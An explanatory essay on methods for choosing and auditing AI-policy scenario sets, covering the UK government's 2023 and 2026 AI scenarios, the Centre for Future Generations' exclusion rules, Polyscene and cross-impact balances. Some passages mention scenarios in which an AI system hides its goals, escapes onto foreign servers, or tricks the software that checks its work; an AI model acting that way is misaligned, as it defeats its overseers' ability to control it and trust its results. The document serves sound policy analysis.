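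If the team had not thought of the closed and unsafe world, the largest regret would still be 4 for oversight, but it would drop to 3 for resilience and 4 for waiting, so the team would choose resilience. If the missing world then arrived, resilience would score 3, when another option would have scored 8. Leaving out any one of the other three worlds instead would not have changed the choice.

The team needs to check how much it would lose by choosing wrongly in each world, as well as which option is best. Oversight is best in both closed worlds, but resilience is only 2 points behind it in the safe one and 5 points behind in the unsafe one. A team that checked only which option is best might have dropped the closed and unsafe world as a duplicate. The three remaining worlds would have looked like a good set, because a different option is best in each.

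If the team averaged the scores instead of comparing regrets, a missing scenario could still mislead it. Oversight has the best average across all four worlds, 5.75, but the worst once the closed and unsafe world is left out. Averaging also gives repeated scenarios more weight. If the team writes three versions of slow progress and one of each other world, waiting beats oversight by 5.67 to 5.5. The largest regrets stay the same, because a copy adds no new worst case. A set can easily fill up with near copies, as it did when the US emergency agency wrote 15 scenarios and 12 were about terrorism.

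Minimising regret has weaknesses too. It gives a far-fetched world as much influence as a likely one, so a team shouldn't add every disaster it can imagine. It is also sensitive to individual scores. If resilience scored 4 instead of 3 in the closed and unsafe world, it would tie with oversight, and at 5 it would win. The team should therefore spend more time on that score than on most of the others in the table.

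### The British scenarios of 2023

*AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) records how the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) made this kind of choice. GO-Science developed the scenarios quickly to inform the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, and consulted over 70 experts from industry, academia and government.

The team began with 27 uncertainties and sorted them into five groups: the capability of AI, access to it, its safety, how much people use it, and global cooperation. It gave each group two extreme outcomes for 2030, such as controlled or open access, which made 32 combinations. Using morphological analysis, it tested each outcome against every other and removed combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent. That left 13, and a vote among experts helped identify the five scenarios that were sufficiently "diverse and interesting". The team then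 wrote the narratives and scored each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| Scenario (2023) | Access | Safety | Capability | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

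City-block distance measures how far apart two scenarios are by simply adding up the differences between their scores. For "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and "Wild West", it is 0 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 5, compared with a mean of 8.8 across all ten pairs.

Two scenarios can be up to 20 points apart, but five can't all be that far from one another. On each axis, a team gets the most separation by putting two scenarios at one end and three at the other, which places six of the ten pairs 4 points apart. The highest possible mean distance is therefore 12, and 8.8 is respectable. The closest pairs are 5 points apart. One is the pair just calculated, and the other is "AI Disrupts the Workforce" and "Knife's Edge".

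The average doesn't show a serious gap, though. On these scores, no scenario is both closed and unsafe, which is the world that decided the unit's choice. Both open scenarios are unsafe, and all three closed ones score 4 or 5 for safety. Access and safety therefore have a correlation of −0.94, close to the minimum of −1.

The experts' judgements explain part of this pattern. They thought open access fitted best with lower safety, because open models are harder to regulate. But they matched controlled access with higher capability, higher use and more cooperation, not with greater safety. GO-Science warned that a market dominated by a few closed models could be prone to safety failures if those models had undetected biases.

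No scenario scores above 3 for cooperation either, partly because GO-Science deliberately left out largely benign futures so that departments could use the set to stress-test policies. That is a sensible aim, but cooperation isn't always benign, since states might agree on rules that don't work. GO-Science also named stronger international collaboration as a "low regret" area for policy, although it had no highly cooperative scenario in which to test that.

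These five sets of scores describe only the scenarios. GO-Science picked the scenarios from 32 combinations, so they are not a sample of possible futures, and a correlation of −0.94 is not evidence that open models are less safe. The scores are also ordinal, so a 4 is higher than a 3, but the gap between them may differ from the gap between 1 and 2. The city-block distance treats all gaps as equal and gives a point of safety the same weight as a point of use.

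With so few scenarios, changing one score can alter both the correlation and the range of worlds the set covers. In "Knife's Edge", one system may have become so general that nobody can evaluate it across all its uses, yet the scenario's safety score is 4. When GO-Science rewrote the scenario in 2026, it lowered the score to 1, partly to reflect the story's themes more accurately. A score of 1 in the original would have weakened the correlation to −0.55 and given the set a closed and unsafe scenario. A department that used only the scores in 2023 would have missed that world, though it might have found it by reading the full story.

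### What the 2026 set added and lost

For *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, GO-Science kept the method but treated the effect on jobs and the use of AI as separate uncertainties, bringing the total to six. It also renamed "safety" to "security" and "use" to "adoption". The scores below come from the headings of the narratives.

| Scenario (2026) | Access | Security | Capability | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
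|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The mean distance is 11.6 out of a possible 24, but an extra axis can only increase distances. On the five axes that both sets share, the mean rose from 8.8 to 9.6 and the smallest distance rose from 5 to 7. The correlation between access and security weakened to −0.18. An annex scores access in "Slow Burn" as 2 instead of 3. Using that score would leave the mean unchanged and make the correlation −0.26.

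Because GO-Science moved the scale, we can compare how widely scores vary within each of the two sets, but not how high the scores are. A capability score of 1 in the new set still means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026.

The correlation is weaker largely because of "Take-Off", and would be −0.65 without it. "Take-Off" describes a closed and unsafe world in which a partnership between the US government and leading American companies controls access to the most advanced systems, the leading system has concealed goals, and race pressure leads people to dismiss the warnings. "Slow Burn", "Open Frontier" and "Transformation Economy" roughly match the unit's other three worlds. The unit would have chosen resilience if it had taken its worlds from the 2023 scores, but it would choose oversight with the 2026 scores.

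"Augmented Growth" adds the first high score for cooperation. After some dangerous incidents, allied countries adopt shared safety standards, and AI systems mostly do what people intend. But it is hard to confirm that countries comply, and suspicion is growing that some are cheating. This scenario would matter if the unit were considering whether to train inspectors for an international agreement, because it is the only one of the ten in which inspectors would have much to inspect.

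The revision also left no scenario that combines the most capable AI with open release. "Unpredictable Advanced AI" had scored 5 for both capability and access, but GO-Science merged it into "Take-Off" because the two overlapped. "Take-Off" scores only 2 for access, and the one remaining scenario with open access scores 1 for capability. Suppose the unit added a scenario with both, and that resilience scored 8 in it, oversight 2 and waiting no better than 2. The largest regret would then be 6 for oversight and still 5 for resilience, so the choice would switch back to resilience. There may be a good argument that open models will never reach the frontier, but the unit should hear it before leaving that scenario out.

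Departments can also narrow a set for their own purposes. The health department used only "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off", because it assumed that advanced AI would exist and wanted to know how the health and care system would use it. It extended these scenarios further into the future and tested them in interviews with clinicians, regulators and others. These changes made the set more relevant to health, but they left out "Open Frontier", in which attackers using AI frequently disrupt critical infrastructure. A hospital deciding how much to spend on backup systems would probably want to include it.

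### Calculating the most different set

A team can calculate which scenarios differ most instead of holding a vote. *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* (2016) identifies two common faults in scenario sets. A set can be conservative, with every scenario close to business as usual, or unbalanced, with an arbitrary mix of conservative and extreme scenarios. The paper's remedy, Scenario Diversity Analysis, generates sets that maximize a mathematical measure of diversity. Carlsen and his colleagues also checked an existing set of storylines for climate change research and found that it was less diverse than it could have been.

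La Prospective supplies the input for such a calculation by listing the combinations that remain after a consistency check. *Choosing diverse sets of plausible scenarios in multidimensional exploratory futures techniques* (Lord, Helfgott and Vervoort, 2015) describes software that searches such a list, which may contain hundreds or thousands of entries, for a small set whose members differ as much as possible. People disagree about which factors belong in the analysis and what counts as a big difference, so the software looks for sets that remain diverse under different answers. The agricultural research network CGIAR and its partners used it for regional scenarios about food security, livelihoods and environmental change. However, the search cannot recover a combination that the consistency check wrongly removed.

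The unit can do a small version by hand, counting the drivers on which two combinations differ. In the workshop's four scenarios, the average pair differs on 2.5 of the four drivers. The highest possible average for four scenarios is 2.67, which the workshop could have reached by adding an international agreement to "Many hands". Despite the high score, alignment in the workshop's set fails whenever AI automates research and succeeds otherwise. Adding the agreement would keep that pattern and create another, because an agreement would then exist only where no single developer leads.

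No other choice of four scenarios would avoid the problem. To reach the maximum, each driver must be yes in two scenarios and no in the other two. There are only three ways to divide four scenarios into two pairs, so with four drivers, at least two must divide them the same way and will always match or always differ. A team limited to four scenarios can at least choose which drivers to tie together, ideally a pair whose connection makes little difference to its options.

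Eight scenarios would solve the problem, because the eight combinations with an even number of yeses include every yes/no pairing of any two drivers exactly twice. But the average difference between scenarios drops to 2.29 drivers, and few ministers will read eight stories. Carlsen and Talebian found a similar trade-off in real scenario sets. Though the sets were fairly diverse, a larger set may cover more of the possible futures but with some redundancy.

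Other versions of the calculation define a good set differently. In *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*, Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022) note that most authors want scenarios that are internally consistent and different enough from one another. In *Scenario search*, Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues (2025) also want the set to be comprehensive, and they use optimisation to find such sets for complex systems like cities and energy grids.

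The probabilistic school can also help with this kind of selection. *Generating sets of diverse and plausible scenarios through approximated multivariate normal distributions* describes a method that needs relatively few numerical estimates from the team. The method assumes that the uncertainties, including those nobody can measure, jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution, and it selects scenarios along the main directions in which they vary. That assumption might be tolerable for the growth of computing power, but it fits a binding agreement poorly, because an agreement is either in force or not, while a bell curve puts most of the probability on values in the middle.

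All these calculations measure how differently the scenarios are described. None of them needs the unit's options as input, so the unit would still have to score those options in each scenario afterwards.

### Searching for the conditions in which a policy fails

In scenario discovery, the team starts with a policy and looks for the conditions in which it fails. Those conditions become the scenario. Bryant and Lempert set out a computer-assisted version in 2010. Such methods address complaints listed in *Scenario discovery* (2025), a university lecture that quotes Bryant and Lempert. People often see traditional scenarios as arbitrary or biased, and it is difficult to know in advance which few will matter for a policy.

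The team first states a policy and a goal it can check. It then runs a simulation many times with different inputs and marks the runs in which the policy misses the goal. Finally, an algorithm looks for a short description of the marked runs, such as "demand grows by more than 3 per cent a year and rainfall drops by a tenth". Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues tested the results with decision-makers in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (2015). They define a scenario in this method as a set of future states in which a proposed policy fails to meet its goals.

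Analysts judge the description by its coverage, which is the share of all failures that it includes, and its density, which is the share of the cases it includes that are failures. A broad description usually has high coverage and low density. Adding conditions tends to raise density and lower coverage.

With only 16 combinations, the unit can use judgement instead of a simulation. Suppose it decides that waiting fails if AI research is automated and at least two of these are also true: there is no reliable alignment method, rivals are close behind the leader, and no international agreement is in force. Waiting then fails in four of the 16 combinations.

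| Description | Combinations | Failures | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research is automated | 8 | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| Research is automated and alignment fails | 4 | 3 | 75% | 75% |
| Research is automated and rivals are close | 4 | 3 | 75% | 75% |
| Research is automated and there is no agreement | 4 | 3 | 75% | 75% |

The three longer descriptions are equally good by these measures, but they would make very different stories. A minister who reads about failed alignment may fund research, while one who reads about a missing agreement may send negotiators. The team should therefore show the minister all three, not just the one the software lists first.

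The search also turns up a failure that the workshop missed. In this scenario, research is automated, rivals are close, a reliable alignment method exists and there is no agreement. Each developer's systems do what that developer intends, but some developers intend harm or will sell their systems to anyone.

Probabilistic modified trends is the natural source of runs for scenario discovery, since its simulations already produce many of them. The unit could mark the runs in which AI systems can complete 1,000-hour tasks before any inspectors are in place, then look for what those runs have in common. It should treat the share of marked runs as the probability of that failure only if it also believes the probabilities that went into the simulation.

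Another overview, also titled *Scenario discovery*, lists applications in climate adaptation, climate mitigation and water management. A water planner can check a model of rivers and reservoirs against past measurements, but no comparable model exists of how automated research affects the chances of a treaty. For AI, the search might mostly return the modeller's own assumptions, though it would at least show which of them make the policy fail.

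Knowing where one policy fails is also not enough to show where the choice of policy matters. If oversight and resilience fail in the same conditions as waiting, the unit has good reason to look for a fourth option, but it has learned nothing about which of the three to choose. It should therefore search for the conditions in which each option fails and compare the results.

Failures can also be near copies of one another. *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) proposes an optimisation that selects a few scenarios that both reveal where policies are vulnerable and differ from one another. In the unit's example, three of the four failures differ from each other on two drivers. The fourth, in which alignment fails, rivals are close and there is no agreement, differs from each of the others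 on only one. A team that wanted three diverse failures would drop the fourth, but should probably keep it as a separate stress test because it is arguably the worst.

### Generating every reachable outcome

Neither of these approaches explains how the world would get from the present to the selected combination. Automated planning, a branch of AI, can do that by searching for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting point to a goal. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) replaces the goal with a limit on the number of events, and its program returns one story for each outcome reachable within that limit.

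An analyst first describes the subject to the program, including the actors, what each of them wants, the actions they can take, and what each action requires and changes. The analyst also states the client's concerns, the drivers that distinguish one outcome from another, and the outcome the client expects. Polyscene rejects a sequence of events if:

- it breaks a rule about what can be true at the same time
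- it leaves all the client's concerns as they were at the start
- it ends in the outcome that the client already expected
- an actor does something that serves none of its aims, or an event has no connection to the rest of the story.

If several acceptable sequences end with the same driver values, the program keeps only one.

Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of the problem Shell faced in 1972. The two drivers are whether the oil exporters stay united and whether the region goes to war. If at most three events can occur, there are 14 possible sequences, including one with no events. Polyscene keeps two of them. In one, war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel and the exporters impose an embargo. In the other, the exporters split and the importer's economy grows.

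The larger test concerned conflict between China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. The program started from their relations on 1 January 2021, drawn mainly from a database of news reports, and had 65 types of action available. Each of the 15 pairs of countries could be at war or not, so there were 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible combinations of wars. With a limit of five events, Polyscene reached eight of these combinations in about eight seconds on a laptop.

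Five pairs of countries went to war in at least one of the eight scenarios. Three of those pairs fought within the next five years: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. The other two pairs (Iran and Ukraine, Russia and the United States) did not fight, and neither did any of the ten pairs that the program left at peace. Someone who picked five of the 15 pairs at random would have about a 2 per cent chance of including all three that fought.

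That comparison overstates the program's success, because the wars were not equally surprising. In the starting data, Iran was already hostile to Israel and the United States, and Russia and Ukraine had imposed sanctions on each other. Abdelwahed and colleagues also published their model in 2026, when they knew what had happened, and they present the comparison as an illustration, not an independent test. They counted a two-day exchange of strikes as a war, a much looser definition than the one they used for the starting data.

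The paths in the scenarios were less accurate than the outcomes. In the scenario for Russia and Ukraine, Ukraine appeals to Iran for support and threatens Russia before Russia attacks. In the scenario where only Iran and the United States fight, Iran strikes first, but in June 2025 the United States struck first. An analyst who used these scenarios for early warning would have watched for some of the wrong events.

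Raising the limit on events also increased the number of outcomes, from five with a limit of four events to eight with five, nine with six and 11 with seven. The wars between Russia and Ukraine and between Iran and the United States overlapped in June 2025, but the program could not reach that combination with only five events.

A second test, on shipping, had the same problem. The scenarios for the Suez Canal included the diversion of container ships away from the Red Sea, which began in December 2023. They did not include the production stoppages a month later, when Tesla, Volvo and other manufacturers halted European plants because parts were late. In the model, a stoppage required six earlier events: a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock. The scenarios for the Panama Canal included shipping lines diverting cargo, but because of a blockage instead of the drought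 that caused it. They could not include moving cargo across Panama by rail, as the shipping company Maersk did, because the model had no railway.

To apply Polyscene to AI, the unit could take the actors and their aims from La Prospective's actor table, and possible events from the storylines of an intuitive logics workshop. Four yes-or-no drivers allow at most 15 outcomes besides the expected one. The program doesn't rank outcomes by likelihood, so it needs no probabilities, and an unfamiliar future is as likely to be selected as a familiar one. But it distinguishes outcomes only by their drivers, so the unit would again have to score its options afterwards to see which differences matter.

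Describing the subject would be the hard part. For the conflict test, Abdelwahed and colleagues could use an established classification of events between states. They had none for shipping, so they assembled 17 actions from several sources. The unit would also have to assemble its own list of actions for AI.

The unit would also have to examine Polyscene's rules for a connected story. Polyscene treats an event that no actor intends as a happening, and requires every happening to lead to a later action by some actor. If the unit didn't know an AI system's goals, it would probably enter the system's escape onto foreign servers as a happening. The program would then reject any story in which the system escaped and nobody responded. An analyst can switch this rule off, and would be wise to do so in a study of advanced AI.

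## Auditing a scenario set for hidden assumptions

A hidden assumption is a claim about the world that is built into a scenario set without being stated or tested. Rules for writing scenarios can create these assumptions, as Polyscene's ban on events that nobody responds to can. Others arise by accident. The workshop's four stories for 2032, for example, linked failed alignment to automated research, though nobody had proposed that link.

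An audit looks for hidden assumptions in a finished scenario set. Anyone with the scenarios can start one, but how far they can take it depends on how much the team wrote down.

### Five steps

The auditor first lists whatever stays the same in every scenario. The unit's four drivers leave out war, so none of its 16 combinations includes a war. Some constants are harmless facts, but others are there because changing them would embarrass somebody. *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation* (2022) argues that scenarios from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, assume rapid growth in poor countries because developing countries hold the majority on the panel. It also argues that the panel would not dare to forecast a war. A government unit might hesitate to write a scenario in which its own government breaks an AI agreement.

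The second step is to list driver values that always occur together, as open access and low safety did in the British set of 2023. The auditor puts the scenarios in rows and the drivers in columns, compares the columns two at a time, and asks the team to explain each match. Some matches will be accidental, because four or five scenarios are too few to vary every driver separately.

Third, the auditor classifies every excluded combination as self-contradictory, hard to believe, or outside the client's remit. La Prospective tends to mix up these grounds, but only a contradiction justifies excluding a combination permanently.

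Fourth, the auditor finds where judgement replaced the stated procedure. This usually happens near the end, when a long list of scenarios has to be shortened. *Socio-technical energy scenarios* (Weimer-Jehle, Vögele et al., 2020) lists a German study that produced 1,725 storylines for statistical analysis and worked out four in detail. Most readers will see only those four, however rigorously the full set was produced.

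Finally, the auditor reverses one assumption, identifies which excluded combinations become possible again, and checks whether any of them would change the client's choice between options.

The three schools leave very different records for this work.

| What the auditor needs | Intuitive logics | La Prospective | Probabilistic modified trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| What never varies | Only by comparing the stories | Partly, from the list of components | Partly, from the list of events |
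| Values that occur together | Only by tabulating the stories | In the list of surviving combinations | In the cross-impact estimates |
| Exclusions | No record | Written rules, often without the grounds | Few, since unlikely combinations get low probabilities |
| Judgement | Mostly unrecorded | In the scores, but not in the leadership's final choice | In the probabilities, but often not in the choice of baseline |
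| Reversing an assumption | Write a new story | Delete a rule and list again | Change a number and run again |

Intuitive logics is the hardest of the three methods to audit for hidden assumptions. Lloyd and Schweizer, in *Objectivity and a comparison of methodological scenario approaches for climate change research*, criticise the methods that traditionally supply a scenario's logic as very subjective. A workshop could fix part of this with little effort by keeping its sticky notes and recording which axes it rejected and why. The probabilistic school's record is the easiest to test, but the choice of what to measure can hide a large assumption. If the unit of measurement is the length of software tasks, every run depends on the assumption that progress in software is a guide to progress in research.

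### From 25 parameters to ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published enough about its method for outsiders to carry out all five steps. Its 2025 exercise, *The future of AI*, has five scenarios with two endings each.

| Scenario | First ending | Second ending |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | A bright winter | Decentralised mayhem |
| Big AI | The agent economy | Silicon blackmail |
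| Diplomacy | Licensed utopia | Unstable pause |
| Arms race | Hot war | Multipolar world |
| Take-off | The cognitive revolution | Loss of control |

The Centre for Future Generations began in August 2024 with 25 parameters that could change major decisions about policy, investment or research. It then kept nine that were as causally independent of one another as possible, and set the others aside as too far upstream or downstream. Each of the nine is a yes-or-no statement:

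- AI agents are economically useful.
- AI agents can speed up the whole of AI research at least threefold, whether or not anyone uses them that way.
- Guardrails prevent large-scale misuse.
- A scalable alignment method exists, meaning one that keeps working when people can no longer give AI systems accurate feedback.
- The US lead over China is narrow.
- One developer is a clear front-runner, at least a year ahead of its competitors.
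- Powerful open-weight models exist, which anyone can download.
- The US and China are in an escalating AI race.
- A multilateral safety agreement is in force.

Each of the unit's four drivers closely resembles an item on this list. The nine statements give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The Centre reduced these to about ten narratives, then to the published set after 20 outside experts commented.

All the scenarios make similar assumptions about growth in computing power, which are set out in an appendix. In each one, the largest training run initially grows by between 2.5 and 3.5 times a year, and the growth rate then falls, with a few exceptions for particular events. The Centre's background page puts the historical growth rate since 2010 at four to five times a year, so even "Take-off", which a reader might take as the upper limit for computing power, assumes a slowdown from the start. The Centre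 has reasons for expecting a slowdown, such as limits on electricity and chips.

The background page also ties several drivers together. If progress is slow, the Centre expects governments to feel too little urgency to nationalise the leading developers. If progress is fast, it expects open-weight developers to fall behind. The success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek led the Centre to weaken this second link before publication by adding a "Take-off" ending with more developers in more countries. The Centre also thinks deep cooperation between the US and China is unlikely in slow worlds without a serious accident or misuse. Even in "Diplomacy", a major AI incident triggers the slowdown in training. A foreign ministry could easily conclude that it must wait for a disaster before negotiating, and nothing in the set tests that conclusion.

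### What the four rules remove

The Centre's methodology page prints four exclusion rules. The table applies them in order, exactly as their codes appear.

| Combination removed | Combinations left | Main ground given | Combinations that return if only this rule goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 512 | | |
| No automated research and no scalable alignment | 384 | Alignment matters less there | 42 |
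| Clear front-runner, narrow US lead and no agreement | 336 | Cannot be true at present | 30 |
| Powerful open weights and no guardrails | 252 | Other cases are more relevant | 70 |
| Escalating race and no automated research | 210 | Unrealistic | 42 |

You can check the total by grouping the parameters that share a rule. The rules allow five of the eight combinations of automated research, alignment and the race, seven of the eight for the front-runner, the US lead and the agreement, and three of the four for open weights and guardrails. No rule restricts useful agents, so both values remain possible. The total is therefore 2 × 5 × 7 × 3 = 210.

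Automated AI research is absent from half of the original 512 combinations, but from only 42 of the 210 that remain. All 42 have a scalable alignment method and no escalating race, so the rules exclude any world without automated AI research that has an alignment failure or an arms race.

The Centre's reason for the first rule is that AI systems are less likely to become highly capable and agentic without automated research, so misalignment would be less dangerous. That would justify ignoring alignment in slow worlds, but the code requires somebody to have solved it. When the Centre finished in April 2025, the world had neither automated research nor a scalable alignment method. The rule therefore excludes the scenarios' own starting point, and a plateau could only pass the filter if researchers found such a method. The published "Plateau" never mentions this discovery, and its AI systems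 learn to trick the software that checks their work. It would have been better to leave alignment unspecified in slow worlds, which also reduces the number of combinations, without assuming anything about whether the problem has been solved.

The fourth rule is a claim about politics. The Centre argues that AI probably wouldn't become a national security priority without the rapid gains that automated research brings. But governments can race because they expect such gains, even before they happen. The Centre's background page describes AI as already a core geopolitical priority for the US and China and mentions calls for an AI "Manhattan Project". The Centre also says, in its list of discarded parameters, that a disruption of Taiwan's chip industry could both slow the growth of computing power and make a US–China AI race more likely. The rule deserves the label "hard to believe", and the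 case for it isn't especially strong.

### Two rules that conflict with the text around them

The second rule depends on what "narrow" means. The Centre's list of parameters defines a narrow US lead as less than one year, but the explanation of the rule describes a narrow lead as at least one year.

If the list is right, the rule mostly removes a contradiction, since an American developer can't be a year ahead of everyone if it is less than a year ahead of its main Chinese rival. But if a US "lead" of less than a year includes being behind, the rule would also have removed the possibility of a Chinese front-runner, and that exclusion is unstated.

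If the explanation is right, the rule removes worlds in which an American company is more than a year ahead of everyone and no agreement exists. Such worlds are not contradictory, and the workshop's "Runaway leader" scenario starts from one.

The third rule conflicts with its own explanation. The Centre says it skipped worlds in which powerful open models cause no great harm because it thought cases of misuse mattered more for policy, not because it considered such worlds unlikely. But the code beside this explanation removes open weights *without* guardrails, which is the misuse case the Centre wanted to keep. The definition of guardrails adds to the problem because it covers only those in closed models and biological design tools, which could work perfectly while criminals misuse an open model.

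The published stories suggest that the team followed the explanation and that the code is a mistake. In "Decentralised mayhem", a research collective breaks the safeguards on an openly released model, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

Correcting either code changes which combinations remain, but the total stays at 210, so an auditor who checked only the total would have missed both problems. Reversing the guardrail value in the third rule replaces 70 combinations with 70 others, and reversing the US lead in the second rule replaces 30 with 30 others.

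Leaving out open models that are not misused is legitimate for a set about risks, and the Centre says that it does so. The omission becomes a hidden assumption once somebody uses the set for another purpose. An official deciding whether to restrict open models would find no scenario in which powerful ones spread without serious harm. "A bright winter" comes closest, but in "Plateau" the models that companies release openly are often older or smaller. The official should add the missing combination back before using the set to test a ban.

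### Where judgement took over

All four rules together still left 210 combinations, which the Centre had to reduce to about ten narratives. It grouped them by discussion, asking which clusters were "must-have" scenarios and whether changing a parameter would alter the story's implications. The Centre says it had no target number of scenarios but aimed for no more than ten so as not to overwhelm readers. Ten is a sensible limit, but it did not come from the morphological analysis.

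Later changes relied even less on the 512 combinations. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict. Outside experts suggested that rival states might instead settle into a long, cautious standoff, so the team gave "Arms race" a second ending. This was probably the most useful correction in the process. No exclusion rule could have produced it, because none of the nine parameters distinguishes war from a standoff.

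The introduction simplifies the set by arranging the scenarios by two variables, whether progress is fast or gradual and whether development is centralised or decentralised. Someone who reads only the introduction would mistake the set for a two-axis exercise with an unusual number of scenarios.

The Centre is open about all of this. It calls its method a blend of structured tools and expert judgement, admits that the grouping lost some variations, and names its outside experts. Most of the criticisms here are possible only because it published its definitions and reasons. If it had published only the five stories, its work would have looked more consistent and been much harder to check.

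### Dropping two rules at once

Reversing one assumption at a time can miss combinations that two rules each exclude. Dropping only the first rule brings back 42 combinations, and dropping only the fourth brings back a different 42. Dropping both brings back 126, because another 42 break both rules. In those last 42, the US and China race each other, nobody has a scalable alignment method, and AI research isn't automated.

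The unit would want at least one of these 42. For example, two governments might deploy unreliable AI systems in their armed forces and power grids because each fears that the other will do so first. This could go badly even if the systems aren't highly capable. The unit's options might also perform differently in that case, since inspecting private developers helps less when the state is the customer pressing for speed. An auditor should therefore drop rules in pairs whenever they share a parameter, as these two share automated research.

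### Cross-impact balances

The Centre's rules treat each combination as either allowed or forbidden. In cross-impact balances, a form of cross-impact analysis without probabilities, analysts score how strongly one driver influences another and use the scores to determine which combinations are consistent. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed the method in 2001 and published a full description in 2006.

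*Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) describes a method in which experts judge whether each value of each driver promotes or restricts each value of every other driver. They usually use a scale from −3 (strongly restricting) to +3 (strongly promoting). To test a combination of values, the analyst adds up the scores that those values give to every possible value of each driver. The combination is self-consistent if no driver has another value with a higher total than the one in the combination.

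A small example can test the Centre's fourth rule. Its three drivers are automated research, a US–China AI race, and a blockade that cuts off chips from Taiwan. The scores are invented, but their directions follow the Centre's remarks about Taiwan. Each score shows the push towards "yes", and "no" gets the same score with the opposite sign.

| If this is true | Push towards automated research | Push towards a race |
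|---|---|---|
| Research is automated | | +2 |
| Research is not automated | | −1 |
| There is a race | +1 | |
| There is no race | −1 | |
| There is a blockade | −2 | +2 |
| There is no blockade | 0 | 0 |

The combination of a blockade, a race and no automated research is self-consistent. Automated research gets −2 from the blockade and +1 from the race, a total of −1, so "no" is the right value. The race gets +2 from the blockade and −1 from the lack of automation, a total of +1, so "yes" is right. Nothing in the table influences the blockade, so either value is acceptable.

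The combination of a race, no blockade and no automated research fails. The race pushes research towards automation, with a total of +1, and the lack of automation pushes against the race, with a total of −1. The values for the race and for research are therefore both wrong.

Three of the eight combinations pass:

- automated research and a race, without a blockade
- none of the three
- a blockade and a race, without automated research.

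The last of these breaks the Centre's rule. Someone who believes the rule could change one score, the effect of a lack of automation on a race, from −1 to −3. The race then totals −1 during a blockade, and the third combination becomes a blockade with neither a race nor automated research. Both sides can now see that they disagree about one score, which determines whether a blockade would do more to start a race than a lack of automation would do to prevent one.

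In a larger example, Weimer-Jehle models five people who influence one another's opinions. Each can agree, disagree or be indifferent, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations, but only two are self-consistent. Tom and Ray hold the same opinion in both, although neither influences the other directly. When two drivers always match, indirect influence may therefore be the reason, so it is worth asking for an explanation before calling the match a mistake.

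### The climate panel's missing futures

The best-known use of the method as an audit concerns climate change. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, published in 2000, based its scenarios on four storylines about population, economic growth, technology and politics. The writing team judged which population projections suited which storylines, and the report explains that combining the drivers freely was "simply not possible". The report treated all four storylines as equally possible. It left out futures in which the world collapses into chaos, partly because emissions might be low in them and people would have more immediate problems.

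The final choice also depended on more than the writing team's analysis. When governments met in Kathmandu in March 2000 to approve the summary, the meeting added two illustrative scenarios to the four main ones. The summary merged the coal-heavy and oil-and-gas-heavy versions of one storyline into a single fossil-intensive group.

Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, broke the storylines into assumptions about individual drivers and used cross-impact balances to score how well the assumptions fitted together. They also generated a very large number of other combinations and ranked them in the same way, which let them test the published storylines and look for consistent combinations that the panel had missed.

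The four storylines varied widely in internal consistency, and the set underrepresented futures in which development relies on highly carbon-intensive energy. Schweizer's *Energy Fellowship Report* gives more detail from an earlier version of the test. Some carbon-intensive futures were perfectly consistent and stayed so when she changed individual judgements, even though their emissions might exceed anything the panel had discussed. The panel's lowest-emission scenarios became much more consistent when she strengthened the influence of global environmental policy. She concluded that such policies should be explicit drivers, because otherwise a scenario can depend on an unstated policy.

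Schweizer saw some confirmation in the data, since studies at the time found global emissions following the highest rates the panel had considered. This argument for the neglected futures didn't last. By 2022, *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation* argued that high-emission scenarios relied on a return to coal that was no longer plausible, and criticised the panel for continuing to use them prominently.

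The two criticisms are compatible. In 2000, the panel could have missed a consistent future that may later have become implausible as the energy market changed. The scores measure whether the parts of a combination support one another, not how likely the combination is. They also depend on what experts believed at the time, so a team that relies on them has to repeat the scoring as the evidence changes.

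In an outside assessment of the test, *Telling better stories*, Kemp-Benedict (2012) concluded that the method should be useful for the next round of climate scenarios. But the test relied on scores that experts could dispute, and a better consistency score does not prove that the resulting scenarios lead to better decisions.

### What carries over to AI

The record-keeping carries over well. The Centre's nine parameters form 9 × 8 = 72 ordered pairs, so with two values for each source parameter the team would have needed 144 scores, a modest amount of work for an exercise that took eight months. Readers could then have changed any score, and the conflict over the word "narrow" would probably have come up as soon as two people tried to score it. The search for neglected combinations also carries over, because it needs only the scores and a computer.

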